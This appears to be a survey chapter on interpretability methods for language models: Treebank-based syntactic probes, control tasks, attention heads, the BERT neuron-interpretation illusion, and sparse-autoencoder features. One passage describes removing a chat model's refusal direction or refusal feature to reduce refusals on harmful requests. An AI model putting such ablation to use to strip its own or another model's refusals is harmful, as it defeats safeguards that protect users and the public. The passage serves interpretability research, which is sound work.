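*A task-and-technique centered survey on visual analytics for deep learning model engineering* (Garcia, Telea and colleagues, 2018) sorted more than 40 papers by whether the network was plain feedforward, convolutional or recurrent. It had no category for transformers, which soon replaced recurrent networks in most language research. A plot of one hidden state changing over time suits a recurrent network, which has to pass everything it retains from one word to the next. A transformer can access earlier words directly, so the tools changed, mostly to the diagrams of attention weights that La Rosa and colleagues found in their survey.

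The search in LSTMVis also works for transformers, because it needs only a list of activations for each word and a collection of annotated text. Strobelt and Gehrmann, with Benjamin Hoover, reused the idea in exBERT (2019), a transformer visualization tool. The user picks a word in a sentence, and exBERT finds words with similar internal representations in an annotated collection and counts their grammatical labels. It shows the model's attention next to these results.

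In more recent language models, researchers often look at sparse autoencoder features instead of single units. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing such features, lists the passages that activate each feature most and the words that the feature makes more likely. Showing these passages is much like what Zeiler and Fergus did with image patches, and the passages can likewise come only from text that someone ran through the model.

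## The Penn Treebank and probes for grammar

LSTMVis could find phrases with similar hidden states, but it couldn't measure how much grammar those states contained. Researchers measure this with a probe, a small model that they train to predict a label, such as a part of speech, from a hidden state, without changing the network itself. The Penn Treebank's newspaper text suited this method because it has a tag for every word and a tree for every sentence. Anyone with a trained network could run it on those sentences, train a probe on the hidden states and report the probe's accuracy.

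### Predicting parts of speech

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a recurrent language model whose hidden state for each word depends on the rest of the sentence. Their simplest probe is linear. It turns a word's hidden state $h$ into a probability for each of 45 tags:

$$p(\text{tag}\mid h)=\text{softmax}(Ah+b)$$

Training on 39,832 Treebank sentences determines the values in $A$ and $b$. The probe correctly tagged 97.2% of the words in sentences left out of training.

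A probe can predict part-of-speech tags well even if the hidden state does little more than identify the word, because many words nearly always have the same tag ("the" is an article almost everywhere). Parse trees are a harder test because a word's place in the tree changes from sentence to sentence.

### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether hidden states contain whole trees. They converted the Treebank's phrase trees to dependency trees, in which every word except one hangs from another word, its parent. In "The old dog chased cats", "The" and "old" hang from "dog", while "dog" and "cats" hang from "chased". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them:

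| | The | old | dog | chased | cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| old | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| chased | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cats | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The probe is a single matrix $B$ that multiplies every hidden state. Training looks for the $B$ that brings squared distances between the multiplied vectors as close as possible to the distances in the tree, $d_T$:

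$$\min_B \sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(i,j)-\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\,\Big|$$

Here $s$ is a sentence and $|s|$ its length. Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, and the example shows a mathematical reason. "The", "old" and "chased" are each one link from "dog" and two links from each other. With ordinary distances, "dog" would have to lie exactly halfway between each pair of the three, which is impossible. Squared distances have no such problem, because each link can have its own perpendicular direction:

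| Word | Vector after multiplication by an ideal $B$ |
|---|---|
| chased | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| dog | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| The | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| old | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| cats | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

The vectors for "The" and "cats" differ by (1, 1, 0, −1), whose squared length is 3, the number of links between the two words in the tree. Each vector's own squared length also equals its word's depth, the number of links between that word and "chased". Hewitt and Manning trained a separate probe for depth.

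Distances computed from real hidden states only roughly match those in the tree, so a program has to recover the tree from them. It links the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. Suppose the probe's squared distances are 0.8 for old–dog, 1.1 for dog–chased, 1.2 for chased–cats, 1.4 for The–old and 1.5 for The–dog, with every other pair further apart. The program accepts the first four links, which connect all the words. Three of the four are correct, but "The" is linked to "old" instead of "dog", so the score is 75%.

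A rule that links each word to the next would produce the same tree and the same 75%. The score therefore has to be compared with baselines, and Hewitt and Manning included several. The table shows results on the Treebank's test sentences. BERT is a transformer that Google trained largely by hiding words in text and having it predict them.

| Source of the tree | Correct links | Correlation with true distances |
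|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first recurrent layer | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

BERT-large scores almost 23 points higher than the untrained layer, so most of its lead over simple word order comes from training. The trees also take up few of the 1,024 dimensions in BERT-large's hidden states. A $B$ that reduced the states to 64 or 128 dimensions did as well as a larger one.

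The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains why a language model might need information about syntax. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "store" is next to "was" but four links away from it in the syntax tree, while "chef" is one link away. A model that treated the store as being out of food would make worse predictions about the rest of the story. The post also warns that a probe only tests whether information is present in a form that the probe can extract.

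Hewitt and Manning developed their hypothesis on recurrent models like ELMo and then applied it to BERT without changes. The structural probe therefore doesn't depend on a particular architecture. It needs a vector for each word and many parsed sentences, so the annotation is more likely than the type of network to have influenced this method.

### Attention heads scored against the trees

Transformers also have attention heads, which recurrent networks usually lack. Each head computes its own weights for combining information from different words, and BERT-base has 12 heads in each layer. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested all 144 heads on the Treebank without training anything. For each word, they took the other word with the largest weight as the head's prediction of a grammatical partner. They compared each head with the best fixed rule, such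 as "always pick the next word".

| Relation | Best attention head | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Article to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject to its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Some attention heads clearly specialise, but no single head comes close to parsing a sentence. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, reached the same conclusion using a different annotation scheme. *Dodrio* (2021), an interactive tool, displays attention beside the Treebank's links so that users can look for such heads themselves.

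An attention head's score depends on the annotation conventions. In a phrase like "the dog's tail", the annotation links "dog" to "tail", but one BERT head consistently linked the ending "'s" to "tail" instead. Clark and colleagues counted this as correct, although a strict comparison with the annotation would have scored this regular grammatical pattern as a failure.

A probe trained on the attention weights of all the heads measured what they contain together. It found the right parent for 61% of words, and for 77% when it also received a standard vector for each word. A probe with the word vectors and the distances between words, but no attention weights, got 58%. So attention added about 19 points to what the word vectors and distances provided.

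### Trees that a model builds for itself

Some researchers built models that form trees as part of their computation, without being trained on any trees. They hoped the models would learn grammar because it helps predict words. Shen and colleagues' Parsing-Reading-Predict Network (PRPN), from 2018, groups the words it has read so far and uses the groups to predict the next one. Researchers score such trees with F1, which combines the share of the model's phrases that are in the Treebank's tree with the share of the Treebank's phrases that are in the model's tree.

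Htut, Cho and Bowman (2018), in *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models*, found that the original experiment had trained on the test sentences, without their trees, and had also used the test data for tuning. They reran the published code five times for each setting, with a proper split. AllNLI, in the last row, contains sentences from several genres of written and spoken English.

| Model and training text | Average F1 | Best run |
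|---|---|---|
| Trees that always branch to the right | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Random trees | 21.3 | 21.4 |
| PRPN tuned for parsing, all the newspaper text | 26.4 | 31.1 |
| The same, without the test sentences | 26.2 | 33.0 |
| PRPN tuned for word prediction, without the test sentences | 37.4 | 38.1 |
| The same, trained on AllNLI | 35.0 | 42.8 |

The flaw in the original design mattered little, since removing the test sentences lowered the score by only 0.2 points. The version tuned for predicting words also parsed better than the one tuned for parsing. The best single run came from a model that had never trained on the newspaper, although results in that setting varied a lot and their average was slightly lower. In these experiments, researchers needed the Treebank to score grammar induction but not to train the models.

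The choice of test sentences had a larger effect. Many studies used only newspaper sentences of up to ten words, with the punctuation removed. A baseline that always branches to the right scores 61.7 on those sentences but 16.5 on the full test set. *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2019) confirmed that PRPN is a strong model, but noted that experimental set-ups varied so widely that comparisons between papers meant little.

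### Testing whether the probe learns the answer

A probe is a trained model, so it might learn grammar from the Treebank's labels instead of finding it in the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang tested for this with control tasks. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always have tag 12 and "ran" tag 31. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

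For parse trees, "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (2019) created a random task by assigning each word one of three rules at random, which linked it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The paper defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

| Task and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
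|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Tags, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Parents, bilinear (one matrix for each pair of words) | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Parents, one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The more flexible probes gained little or nothing in tagging accuracy but were far better at memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity for tags to 16.6 and barely changed accuracy. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for tags, so the Treebank's size, usually an advantage, also makes it easier for a large probe to memorise.

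Selectivity can also change the interpretation of a network's layers. ELMo's first recurrent layer gave slightly better tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may give better tagging only because it makes the word easier to identify.

A high score on random tags shows that a probe could have memorised the real ones, not that it did. Hewitt and Manning's own results also partly answer the objection. If their structural probe could learn to parse from the words' identities alone, it should have done well on ELMo's vectors without context, but it got only 26.8% of links right on them. The objection is therefore much stronger against large probes than against theirs.

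### Nonsense words

Meaning could also help a probe guess the tree. Anyone who sees the words "dog", "chase" and "cats" can guess which go together without knowing any grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed this help by replacing words with invented ones of the same grammatical type, which left the trees unchanged. "The old dogs chase cats" would become something like "The brask plones threave cluds". They called the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem.

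They trained two probes, the structural probe and a parser trained directly to predict the correct tree, on ordinary sentences from the English Web Treebank, a later collection of annotated internet text. They then tested both probes on ordinary and nonsense sentences. Across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT), the parser's score was an average of 15.4 points lower on nonsense, though with BERT it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points.

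The structural probe did worse. Its score was the correlation between predicted and true distances, and the baseline was the most typical tree for a sentence of each length. BERT's lead over that baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. With GPT-2, the probe did slightly worse than a baseline that links neighbouring words.

The baselines do well partly because the test leaves out the direction and label of each link. A five-word sentence then has only 125 possible trees, and some are far more common than others. With directions and labels, it would have over a billion.

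Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's results show that scores on ordinary text overstate how much of the tree a probe recovers from grammar alone. They don't conclude that the models lack grammar, because the probes were trained on real words and may have relied on meaning because it was available. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense, but the researchers didn't have enough invented words for that.

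Later work gives the probes some support. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found that probe accuracy hardly depended on how predictable the words were, but unexpected real words are a milder test than invented ones. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) repeated its analysis on a RoBERTa trained on shuffled sentences. None of the main results held, so knowing which words tend to occur together isn't enough to produce them.

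### Two ways to draw the same tree

Linguists disagree about how to draw some links, and every treebank has to follow one convention. In "has chased the cat from the room", Universal Dependencies (UD), a scheme designed to suit many languages, puts the main verb "chased" at the top and links "room" directly to it. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) puts "has" at the top and links "room" to "from". The Stanford scheme that researchers usually apply to the Penn Treebank puts "chased" at the top, as UD does, but links "room" to "from", as SUD does.

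In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020), Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues trained probes on treebanks in 13 languages, each annotated in both Universal Dependencies (UD) and Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD). With BERT, the average score was 3 points higher for UD in the best layer and 4 points higher when the probe combined all layers. The gap exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese, but scores were higher for SUD in Basque, Turkish and, to some extent, Finnish.

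Ordinary parsers, which also adjust BERT's weights, scored about the same on both schemes (89.9% and 89.6%), so SUD is not simply harder to learn. But UD trees are flatter, and the preference for UD was stronger where the two schemes' trees differed more in shape. The preference may partly reflect the shape of the trees rather than the theory of grammar behind them.

Hewitt and Manning had expected that using distances would make such disputes matter less, because moving one link leaves most of the tree intact. The averages largely support this, since a difference of 3 or 4 points is small compared with BERT's lead over an untrained network. The choice of annotation scheme matters more for detailed claims about prepositions or auxiliary verbs. Kulmizev and colleagues warn researchers against "conflating the theory-driven annotation therein with scientific fact".

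### Changing the hidden state

Even a perfect probe can't show that a network uses the information the probe finds. *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), a critical review, lists this among the reasons for caution. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that, across 32 models, a model's score on structural probes didn't predict how well it told grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Altering a hidden state and observing the effect gives more direct evidence than a probe score, which cannot show a change in the model's behaviour. Ferrando and Costa-Jussà (2024), for example, located the parts of the language model Gemma 2B that make verbs agree with their subjects in English and Spanish. When they shifted those parts' activations on Spanish sentences in the direction found for English, the model switched between singular and plural verbs.

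Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, combined a structural probe with an intervention. They compared questions like these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

The annotation links "him" or "he" directly to the verb for eating in all three types, so the tree distance is always 1. But at a majority of layers in all 13 language models tested, the probe's distance was longer in the second type and shorter in the third, compared with the first. The differences were modest, roughly 5% to 20%, and fit phase theory, which divides a sentence into domains and predicts that words within the same completed domain are more closely bound.

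The word forms also differ ("him eat", "he ate"), which could explain the result without phase theory. To rule this out, Chen and Chin kept each question's wording but replaced the model's hidden state for the main verb, such as "think", with one from another type of question. They then measured the distances from "what" to the pronoun and from the pronoun to its verb. In 8 of the 13 models, the replacement increased one distance and decreased the other, as the theory predicts. At least these eight models therefore carry grammatical information from the main verb into other hidden states. Chen and Chin leave open whether this information affects what the models write.

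### Other languages and other text

*Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) applied the structural probe to languages other than English. Multilingual BERT was trained on text in 104 languages, and Chi, Hewitt and Manning probed it in 11 of them using Universal Dependencies treebanks. They also trained a probe on ten languages and tested it on the eleventh to see whether the same matrix works for a language not used to train it.

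| Correct links | English | Arabic | Chinese | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two simple baselines | 57.4% | 57.1% | 44.2% | not given |
| Probe trained on the ten other languages | 68.9% | 70.4% | 51.3% | 70.4% |
| Probe trained on the language itself | 80.1% | 72.8% | 66.3% | 76.8% |

On average, the probe trained on other languages improved on the baseline by about 70% as much as a probe trained on the language itself. It did nearly as well in Arabic but much worse in Chinese. The 11 languages in this test of universality aren't a representative sample, because Chi and colleagues needed languages that had large treebanks and were in BERT's training data. Available annotation had also limited the work on English.

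Chi and colleagues also looked for distinctions that the probe had not been trained to make. For each linked pair of words, they subtracted one word's multiplied vector from the other's and drew a t-SNE map of the differences. The pairs formed clusters that largely matched UD's labels for relations such as subject and object, although the probe had trained only on distances. Where the clusters differed from the labels, they suggested distinctions that the annotators had not drawn. Chi and colleagues present this as a way past the main limitation of probing, which is that it detects only properties with labelled training data.

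Evidence on other kinds of English comes mostly from the English Web Treebank, which has about 255,000 words from blogs and other websites. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained structural probes on it, and the probes still beat the raw hidden states by a wide margin. The method therefore works on web text, but because these probes were newly trained, the result doesn't show whether a matrix fitted to the *Wall Street Journal* would work there unchanged.

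Researchers wrote 80,000 artificial sentences to find out where the probes fail. When adverbs came between the subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points at a distance of three words. Probes also struggled with deeply nested clauses and with other nouns near the verb. In ordinary text most linked words are close together, so an average score can hide these failures.

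### Large language models, 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the Penn Treebank. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) adds grammatical structure to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B and checks the effect with a structural probe on 3,000 Treebank trees. The added structure made trees easier for the probe to recover, mainly in the lower and upper layers. Vigneaux and colleagues studied five models, from BERT-base to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, using the *Wall Street Journal* text with its traditional training and test sections. They first restored natural spacing and removed the Treebank's special symbols.

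Vigneaux and colleagues calculated the probe's accuracy separately for each of about 40 grammatical relations. It was most accurate on fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries, and least accurate on links between clauses, such as the one from "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Rarity doesn't explain this, since accuracy was far higher on some equally rare relations. Most of the variation could be predicted from how far apart the linked words usually are and how varied the parent words are in meaning. A relation is easier to recover when its parent words are all similar, so to that extent the probe isn't finding a fully abstract category like "subject", which would apply equally to any words.

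Other recent studies use different data. Diego-Simón and colleagues used the English Web Treebank for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and Chen and Chin used it for 13 models with up to 27 billion parameters. *Derivational Probing* (2025) traces how small pieces of a tree combine from layer to layer. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses no treebank and instead trains probes to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. On argument structure (the nouns and phrases a verb can take), its probes scored higher than the models' own sentence probabilities.

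### Grammar, meaning and conversation

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on grammar in transformers, published up to July 2025. Of these, 69% covered only English, and BERT and its variants accounted for 58% of the individual results. Most of the work dealt with grammatical form, including parts of speech, agreement and tree structure. Questions that involve both grammar and meaning, such as what a pronoun refers to or which part of a sentence a "not" applies to, received much less attention.

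Their explanation partly supports the idea that annotation guided research. They write that the popular topics are "relatively easy to get at with current NLP tools", especially in English. But only 42 of the 337 studies used benchmarks in the sense of ready-made tests of grammar, so topics that were easy to measure were not necessarily scored on a shared test. BERT's early release explains the focus on one model better than any treebank does.

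Models also do worse on the neglected questions. On BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, the typical model chose correctly more than 85% of the time for every kind of agreement, but less than 75% of the time for several topics more closely related to meaning. Probing studies show no such difference, and 85% of them report finding the grammar they looked for. Either published probing results are biased towards success, or the presence of information in a model is weak evidence of how well the model uses it.

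Researchers did have some labels for meaning. Clark and colleagues tested BERT on CoNLL-2012, a dataset that marks which expressions refer to the same thing, and found an attention head that picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, close to the 69% of a rule-based program. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) probed for both grammar and meaning, using tasks from traditional language processing. The models' hidden states improved on word vectors that ignore context by a lot for grammar but only a little for meaning. So a lack of annotation can't be the only reason that meaning drew less work.

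There is less evidence on conversation, because Graichen and colleagues counted studies of grammar and had no category for dialogue. Newspaper text is a poor source for studying conversation. The *Wall Street Journal* test sentences that Htut and colleagues used contain only one interjection phrase, so every run scored either 0% or 100% on interjections. The Penn project had also annotated telephone conversations, but a tree for a spoken sentence doesn't record whether the speaker meant it as a question, a joke or a refusal.

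## One neuron in BERT read on four collections of text

To learn what a neuron responds to, language researchers borrowed a method that Zeiler and Fergus had used on photographs and looked at the inputs that activate it most. Unlike a probe, this method needs no labels. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried it on the same neurons with several collections of text and found that a neuron's apparent meaning changed from one collection to the next.

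BERT puts a special marker before the first word of every input. Researchers often use the marker's final hidden state, a list of 768 numbers, as a summary of the whole sentence, and Bolukbasi and colleagues call each of these numbers a neuron. Their main example is neuron 221:

| Corpus | Sentences that activated neuron 221 most |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
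| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | Historical events, in sentences that open with a date |
| Novels published online | A character takes something out of a pocket or briefcase |

A researcher who had only the Quora questions would probably have reported a neuron for song titles.

### Judging ten sentences at a time

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran an unmodified BERT on 624,712 sentences from the three corpora above and a random sample of Wikipedia. If a sentence has the vector $x$, its activation along a direction $v$ is the dot product $x\cdot v$. For neuron 221, $v$ has a 1 in position 221 and zeros everywhere else. For comparison, they used random directions, which mix all 768 numbers in $x$.

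Two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted any property that several of the sentences shared, such as a topic or a sentence structure. Each set contained either the ten most activating sentences in one corpus or ten random ones from it. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from but not how they had been chosen.

| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Average number that fit the pattern |
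|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 6.80 |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 6.89 |
| A random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% | 5.05 |

The most activating sentences clearly have something in common. But at least one annotator also found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random draws, so a researcher who works alone will often see meaning where there is none. The annotators also differed a lot, with one averaging 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

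Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. In AlexNet, by contrast, a random rotation of the units removed 80% of the concepts that network dissection could find. But with only 25 sets, the true rate for neurons could be between about 61% and 91%, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for neurons.

Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would have had 1. Many of the patterns were typical of the corpus they came from. Annotators found relationship advice and programming on Quora, school districts and Olympic facts in Wikipedia, and flirtation in the novels.

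### A map with two coordinates

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to annotator error and partly to two properties of BERT's vectors. Each corpus occupies its own region of the space, and a simple linear classifier could tell most of the corpora apart. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another.

A made-up example with two numbers per sentence instead of 768 shows how these facts combine:

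| Group of sentences | Corpus | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career advice | Quora | 1 | 7 |
| Meanings of songs | Quora | 3 | 6 |
| Village populations | Wikipedia | 4 | 1 |
| Dated events | Wikipedia | 6 | 2 |

If the neuron is the first coordinate, its top Quora sentences are about songs and its top Wikipedia sentences are about dated events. For the second coordinate, the top Quora sentences give career advice and the top Wikipedia sentences are again about dated events. A diagonal direction, which adds the two coordinates, has the same top topics as the first. Some group of sentences lies furthest along any direction we pick, so random directions look as meaningful as neurons.

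Pooling the corpora doesn't solve the problem. Sentences ranked by the first coordinate would start with dated events, followed by village populations, and the songs would rank too low to be seen. This could easily happen with BERT, because the activations of the top ten sentences overlapped for only 38% of pairs of corpora. For the other pairs, one corpus would supply the whole top ten.

A neuron may still track a real concept. Suppose the share of sentences that contain a person's name is 10% for career advice, 40% for songs, 60% for villages and 90% for dated events. The first coordinate then follows names in both corpora, which makes names a global concept. But an annotator who read ten questions about songs would write down "songs". A dataset-level concept becomes more common along a direction only within one corpus's region. The sentences that share a local concept form a cluster, and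 the concept doesn't become more common along any direction.

To look for global and dataset-level concepts, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted a corpus by each neuron's activation, cut it into five equal groups, and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Five frequencies can be ordered in 120 ways, two of which are steady, so a word would show a steady trend by chance 1.7% of the time. They tested 915 words and word fragments that were common in all four corpora.

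Within a single corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, but only 1.6% trended in the same direction in all four corpora. Most trends therefore held only in some corpora, which fits dataset-level concepts. But if the trends in each corpus were unrelated to those in the others, only about 0.06% of pairs would agree across all four, so some global concepts seem to exist too. The quotation mark had a steady trend along the most neurons (125), followed by "can" and "is". Someone reading ten sentences would hardly notice whether "can" was unusually frequent.

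The evidence that patterns come from clusters of similar sentences is weaker. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the top sentences were as close to each other as to their nearest neighbours in the corpus. Directions with a pattern scored 0.026 on average, compared with 0.010 for directions without one. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but both scores are tiny, and in two of the four corpora the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

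The illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the 1% or 10% of sentences furthest from the rest, so unusual sentences cannot fully explain it. They were a plausible cause because they appeared so often among the top sentences. On Quora, the most distant 1% of questions filled 48% of all the top places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons.

### Other ways to read a neuron

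The experiment covered one model and one vector per sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only informally at earlier layers, where they think the same thing happens. They also studied only the strongest activations, as most researchers do. They recommend testing any interpretation on more than one dataset.

Neurons can also be studied without a corpus. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, adapted feature visualisation to text. They made input vectors that didn't have to match a real word. For 924 BERT neurons, these vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real word for each neuron.

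These vectors weren't close to any word. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.124, lower than the 0.15 between BERT's vectors for the unrelated words "sofa" and "unit". An input came close in meaning to a word only when Baeumel and colleagues optimised it for 250 to 450 neurons at once. They conclude that a single neuron doesn't generally represent a word. However, the artificial vectors lay in a part of the space that words don't occupy, so they may show little about how a neuron handles real text. Geirhos and colleagues raised the same objection to synthetic images.

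It is also possible to read a neuron from its weights. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied neurons tied to a specific next word. In a model that predicts the next word, they compared each neuron's output weights $w_i$ with the vector $e_t$ of every vocabulary item $t$:

$$s_i = \max_t\; w_i\cdot e_t$$

When a neuron with a high score for "as" is strongly active, it makes "as" a more likely next word. This interpretation can't change with the corpus, because it is produced without using any text.

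Neo and colleagues did use text to study when such neurons activate. They took 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection that includes code, books and academic writing. They counted how many of the Pile's sources appeared among the most activating passages in each of 50 cases. Every case had at least two sources, and most had three to five. They argue that this makes the illusion less likely, but accept that a neuron could still reach its maximum in only one kind of text. Their argument also covers only neurons with an obvious next word, and they had selected those with the highest scores.

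### Sparse autoencoders and their training text

The text used to train a sparse autoencoder could affect its features even before anyone tries to interpret them, as with images in vision models.

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested this on a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained one autoencoder on the Pile and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both had 32,768 features, the same settings and 400 million tokens of text. As a target they used the model's refusal direction, which earlier researchers had found by subtracting its average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones:

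$$r = \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmful}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmless}})$$

This direction is known to influence whether the model refuses, so a good set of features should include something close to it. The autoencoder trained on conversations had a close match, and its most important feature for approximating the direction activated at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. For the autoencoder trained on the Pile, one of the top three features activated on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. It took more than 32 of the Pile autoencoder's features to approximate the refusal direction as well as a single feature from the conversation autoencoder did.

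Kissane and colleagues also removed single features from the model's activations, replacing each activation vector $c$ with $c-(c\cdot d)\,d$, where $d$ is the unit vector in the feature's direction. On 100 harmful requests, removing the best feature learned from the conversations reduced refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction. The best feature learned from the Pile was less effective, and seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general.

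Standard quality scores barely reflected this. On conversations, the autoencoder trained on conversations explained 81% of the variation in the activations, and the one trained on the Pile explained 75%. Such an average can look acceptable even when the autoencoder has no good feature for the behaviour someone wants to study. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for the autoencoder to learn a separate feature for them.

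They trained only one autoencoder for each combination of model and corpus, which is a weakness because chance also has a large effect on what an autoencoder learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B shared just 30% of their features, though they differed only in their random starting weights. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole result. Kissane and colleagues trained another autoencoder on conversations using Qwen's base model, which had not been trained to chat, and it still captured the refusal direction better than the chat model's autoencoder trained on the Pile. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, likewise found that conversations gave the most effective features for chat applications.

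A feature learned from one kind of text may also fail on another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* searched the model Gemma 2 for features that indicate whether a question can be answered, and found that these features transferred inconsistently to questions from other domains.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found the opposite in some cases. They trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activations that Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet produced from text alone. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, to pictures of it, and to the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about it in languages including Japanese, Russian and Greek.

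These findings are compatible. An autoencoder needs enough examples of a concept to learn a feature for it, and Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts require larger autoencoders. Once the feature exists, any input that the model represents similarly can activate it. Claude accepts images, so a photograph of the bridge can produce activations similar to those from its name. But the bridge feature was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how often features carry over like this.

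Another example from Templeton and colleagues shows how to test an interpretation on new data. A feature activated on a misspelled variable name in a Python program, so it might have detected Python errors, or misspellings in general. They tried it on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, where it activated, and on a misspelling in ordinary English, where it didn't. It also activated on division by zero, so a description based on the first example alone could easily have been too narrow. When they set the feature to a large negative value, the model gave the output that the program would have produced without the mistake.

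### The 2026 debate on single neurons

Templeton and colleagues also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features much easier to interpret. Several groups challenged this view of neurons in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity about as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

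In October, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counts positive and negative activations separately and estimates, from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 on the same data with an improved architecture, and reports that nearly every neuron in its last layer became easy to interpret.

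These researchers use "neuron" to mean a hidden unit of the MLP, the small feedforward network in each transformer layer, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues used it to mean a coordinate of the hidden state that passes between layers. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, so mixing the units would change what the network computes. No such function acts on the coordinates of the hidden state, and the weights that later layers apply to it could compensate for a rotation, so there is less reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. The finding that BERT's coordinates were no more meaningful than random directions is therefore weak evidence about MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress many features into the hidden state but not into the MLP neurons.

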